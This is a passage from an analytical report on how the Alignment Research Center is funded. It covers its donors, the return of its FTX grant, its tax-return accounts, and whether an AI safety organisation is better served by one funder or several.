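| 2022, month not public | FTX Foundation | $1,250,000 | Set aside, then returned less costs |
| July 2022 | Long-Term Future Fund | $72,000 | For a retreat for ELK prizewinners |
| Second half of 2022 | Jaan Tallinn | $2,179,000 | Recommended; very probably paid |
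| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $1,250,000 | General support over two years; apparently paid in 2023 |
| First half of 2023 | Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute | $3,247,000 | Recommended for the evaluations team; at least $1,846,000 paid |
| Probably 2023 | Effective Ventures Foundation USA | $1,500,000 | Paid; original donor not public |
| By July 2023 | Longview Philanthropy | $220,000 | Recommended for the evaluations team |
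| 2024 | Jaan Tallinn | $197,000 | Recommended; general support |

Tallinn gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for him and a few other donors to make. According to the fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022), six recommenders assessed the applicants. For each applicant, every recommender estimated how much good an extra dollar would do as the grant grew. A recommender might think, for example, that a small group's first $500,000 would pay for essential staff and that the next $500,000 would be harder to use well. Tallinn made similar estimates of how much he wanted to rely on each recommender. Software turned these estimates into grant amounts. The recommenders revised their estimates after discussing them, and Tallinn could adjust the final amounts.

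ARC received the largest recommendation in the round, more than a fifth of the total of about $9.5 million. The process favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited about, so the six recommenders did not necessarily all rate ARC highly. The fund warned that some of the grants might fall through, but Tallinn very probably paid this one, since ARC's 2022 revenue would be hard to explain without it.

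The $72,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund was only for a research and networking retreat for winners of the ELK contest. *April 2023: Long-Term Future Fund grant recommendations* (Bergal, 2023) dates the grant to July 2022, and the donation tracker OpenBook lists it as a gift to ARC. The retreat is the only part of ARC's ELK work that year with a publicly identified donor of its own.

ARC also collected small sums from the public. On the donation site Every.org, an appeal for the evaluations team raised $20,544 from 20 people. Donations through the site are unrestricted, but ARC invites anyone giving more than $10,000 to ask for a restriction.

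### The FTX money

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The Alignment Research Center's staff wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the $1.25 million morally belonged, "if not legally", to FTX's customers or creditors, and that they intended to return all of it. They expected to wait until the bankruptcy proceedings became clearer, and promised not to spend the money in the meantime. They said they might change their minds if, for example, customers and creditors unexpectedly got everything back.

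ARC said this was an easy decision because it had not spent most of the money and had other supporters who were happy to fill the gap. It thought the moral question was more complex for organisations that had already spent their FTX grants, especially on projects they would not otherwise have started, and had less chance of raising more. In a 2024 update, ARC said it had returned the grant to the bankruptcy estate, minus an unspecified amount for legal and administrative expenses.

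The gifts in the table for 2022 add up to about $5.0 million, but ARC reported only $4.47 million in revenue. ARC had evidently recorded the FTX grant as a debt, so it did not count as revenue. The 2022 return, as reproduced by Intellispect, includes "other liabilities" of exactly $1,250,000. ARC's assets also grew by about $1.35 million more than its surplus for the year, which is consistent with the FTX money plus about $100,000 in unpaid bills.

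ARC seems to have removed the debt from its books by the end of 2023. Its surpluses through that year total $7.13 million and its total assets were $7.41 million, which implies liabilities of only about $277,000. ARC may have repaid the estate in 2023 and announced the repayment in 2024, or it may have changed how it recorded the money.

Open Philanthropy awarded its second grant in the month FTX collapsed, for exactly the amount ARC had lost. No source connects the grant to the lost money, though the timing and amount suggest it may have been a replacement. Open Philanthropy described it only as general support that followed its March grant, and did not mention FTX. ARC didn't name the supporters who were ready to help.

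Given its amount and timing, the grant may plausibly have replaced funding from FTX. It could also have been an ordinary renewal, since ARC had grown quickly and the money was to last two years. If it replaced FTX funding, it mostly restored the budget ARC had before FTX failed and financed little or no expansion.

### ARC's accounts

The figures below come from ARC's Form 990s, as reproduced by Intellispect (for 2022) and by Grantable, a website for grant applicants (for the other years). The surplus or deficit is revenue minus spending.

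| Year | Revenue | Spending | Surplus or deficit | Total assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $475,650 | $153,352 | $322,298 | $323,598 |
| 2022 | $4,466,022 | $1,425,170 | $3,040,852 | $4,716,204 |
| 2023 | $10,043,597 | $6,272,135 | $3,771,462 | $7,411,763 |
| 2024 | $5,219,369 | $9,054,183 | −$3,834,814 | $3,691,533 |

Without the $4.5 million transfer to METR, ARC would have had a surplus of about $700,000 in 2024.

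Grantable's figures, updated in April 2026, stop at 2024. ARC filed its 2022 and 2023 returns on 15 November of the following year in each case, according to Cause IQ, so on the same schedule it would not file its 2025 return until November 2026.

In 2022 ARC spent $671,392 on salaries and wages. It also gave $262,000 in grants, nearly all to individuals. These grants were probably most of the ELK prize money. ARC spent another $286,244 on outside services other than legal and accounting work.

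### How large was the March grant?

The grant was about 1.7 times the $153,352 ARC spent in 2021, though this comparison slightly overstates the grant's relative size because ARC did not exist until April of that year. The $265,000 was 19% of ARC's actual spending in 2022, or enough to run the organisation for about ten weeks. It would have covered less than three-quarters of the $365,792 ARC paid Mark Xu that year.

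The grant's 6% share of ARC's revenue probably understates how useful the money was when it arrived. ARC began 2022 with net assets of $322,298, and the grant equaled 82% of that. Without new income, ARC's reserves would have lasted about 12 weeks at its later average rate of spending. Tallinn's money came in the second half of the year. The FTX grant may have arrived earlier, but ARC has not published the month, so it is unclear whether Open Philanthropy's grant filled a gap in the spring or added to an already comfortable balance.

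The November grant made Open Philanthropy a more important donor. The website Granted, which draws on foundations' tax returns, dates the Good Ventures payment of about $1.3 million to 2023. ARC also reported no grants receivable at the end of 2022, so the payment very likely counts towards its 2023 revenue and would make up about 12% of it.

Open Philanthropy's two grants total $1,515,000, or 7.5% of the $20.2 million in revenue that ARC reported for 2021 to 2024. Tallinn's share was probably about 21%, assuming he paid every recommendation and that a 2023 payment from Founders Pledge was his.

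### Who paid in 2023 and afterwards?

In 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $3,247,000 for ARC's evaluations team, again the largest amount in its round. Its *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists two funders for the round, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The Future of Life Institute separately published a figure of $1,401,000 for the team in July 2023, and Cause IQ lists $1,846,000 for the team from Founders Pledge. These two amounts add up to exactly $3,247,000, so they almost certainly make up the recommended sum, with Founders Pledge passing on Tallinn's share. Adding all three figures would therefore count the same money twice.

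Cause IQ also lists $1.5 million from Effective Ventures Foundation USA, an umbrella charity that has received money on behalf of several effective altruism projects. The money may have come from one of those projects or from a donor giving through the charity. It could include the $220,000 that Longview recommended.

If all these payments fell in 2023, they and Open Philanthropy's second grant account for about $6.0 million of that year's $10.0 million in revenue. Cause IQ's free page mentions four more grants without naming the donors, and one is probably the Future of Life Institute's. The sources of the remaining $4 million or so are not public. American charities report their large donors to the tax authority, but they can remove the names from the copies they publish.

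If the November grant belongs to 2023, about $1.95 million of ARC's 2022 contributions has no identified donor. The donors who provided its first-year revenue are also unknown. For 2024, the only identified gift is the $197,000 recommended for Tallinn to give, less than 4% of revenue. The table could therefore be missing a large donor. Open Philanthropy's share is more certain because it publishes its grants.

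No later grant to ARC from Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving is publicly known. In November 2025, Open Philanthropy's list of its grants to ARC still contained only the two from 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists for 2025 and 2026 do not include ARC, though both include METR. Moskovitz, whose foundation paid for Open Philanthropy's grants to ARC, joined Tallinn as a funder in the fund's 2026 round.

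ARC reported no government grants in 2022, and none of its known donors is an AI company. ARC will probably need more money soon. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that it was likely to grow rapidly and advertised for a chief of staff whose duties would include funding, but he did not say who would pay for the growth.

### A grant 600 times the size

Coefficient Giving now funds alignment research on a much larger scale. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a 2026 award to Resolution, a nonprofit formerly called Sequent that works on alignment theory and experiments. The grant is about 600 times as large as ARC's March 2022 grant and about eight times everything ARC took in from 2021 to 2024.

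Of the $160 million, $108 million is a base amount, which includes a small budget for grants to others. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution's hiring goes and how much computing it needs. Resolution expects to use AI systems heavily for research and to run small and medium-sized experiments, and it plans to pay well above usual nonprofit salaries. The comparison shows how much more a funder can now spend on ambitious alignment work. It doesn't show that Open Philanthropy undervalued ARC, which had two researchers in early 2022 and could not have spent $160 million sensibly.

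### Several donors or one?

Resolution's experience is a good argument for relying on one large funder. Its grant was confirmed only six weeks after it first spoke with Coefficient Giving. Researchers can plan further ahead when they know their salaries and computing are secure, and their managers can spend less time on applications. ARC's November 2022 grant gave it a little of this security by covering two years.

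The FTX grant was more than a fifth of the money ARC received in 2022. ARC could give it up because other donors were ready to help, whereas a group that depended entirely on FTX might have had to close. Having several donors also makes it easier for an organisation to disagree with any one of them, which mattered for ARC because Karnofsky sat on its board. Tallinn's recommenders assessed ARC separately, which led to a much larger sum.

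But several donors can share the same financial risk. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth tied to AI. A crash in the value of AI companies could therefore hurt ARC's two best-known funding sources at once. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that across the field, independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic has since gone public.

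One commenter on Chen's questions thought a crash might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be worth less if AI had stalled. This is a weak reply in ARC's case, because a slowdown would give its researchers more time to use the money before AI made their work obsolete.

Donors whose wealth comes from outside the technology industry would protect ARC better than more donors from within it. Government money could also help. Britain's AI Security Institute and its partners have put together £27 million for alignment research, although £5.6 million of that is from OpenAI.

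An organisation can also combine the two approaches. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the nonprofit's main supporters. Resolution wants to raise money from a mix of sources once it has shown results.

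In 2022, ARC was better off with several donors than with one. Its costs were mainly salaries, so it could hire researchers one at a time as gifts came in, and it did not need a single funder to commit to an expensive programme in advance. That could change if ARC now needs large amounts of computing to automate its research. A large first grant would then be worth depending on one funder, provided the money lasted until ARC found other donors.
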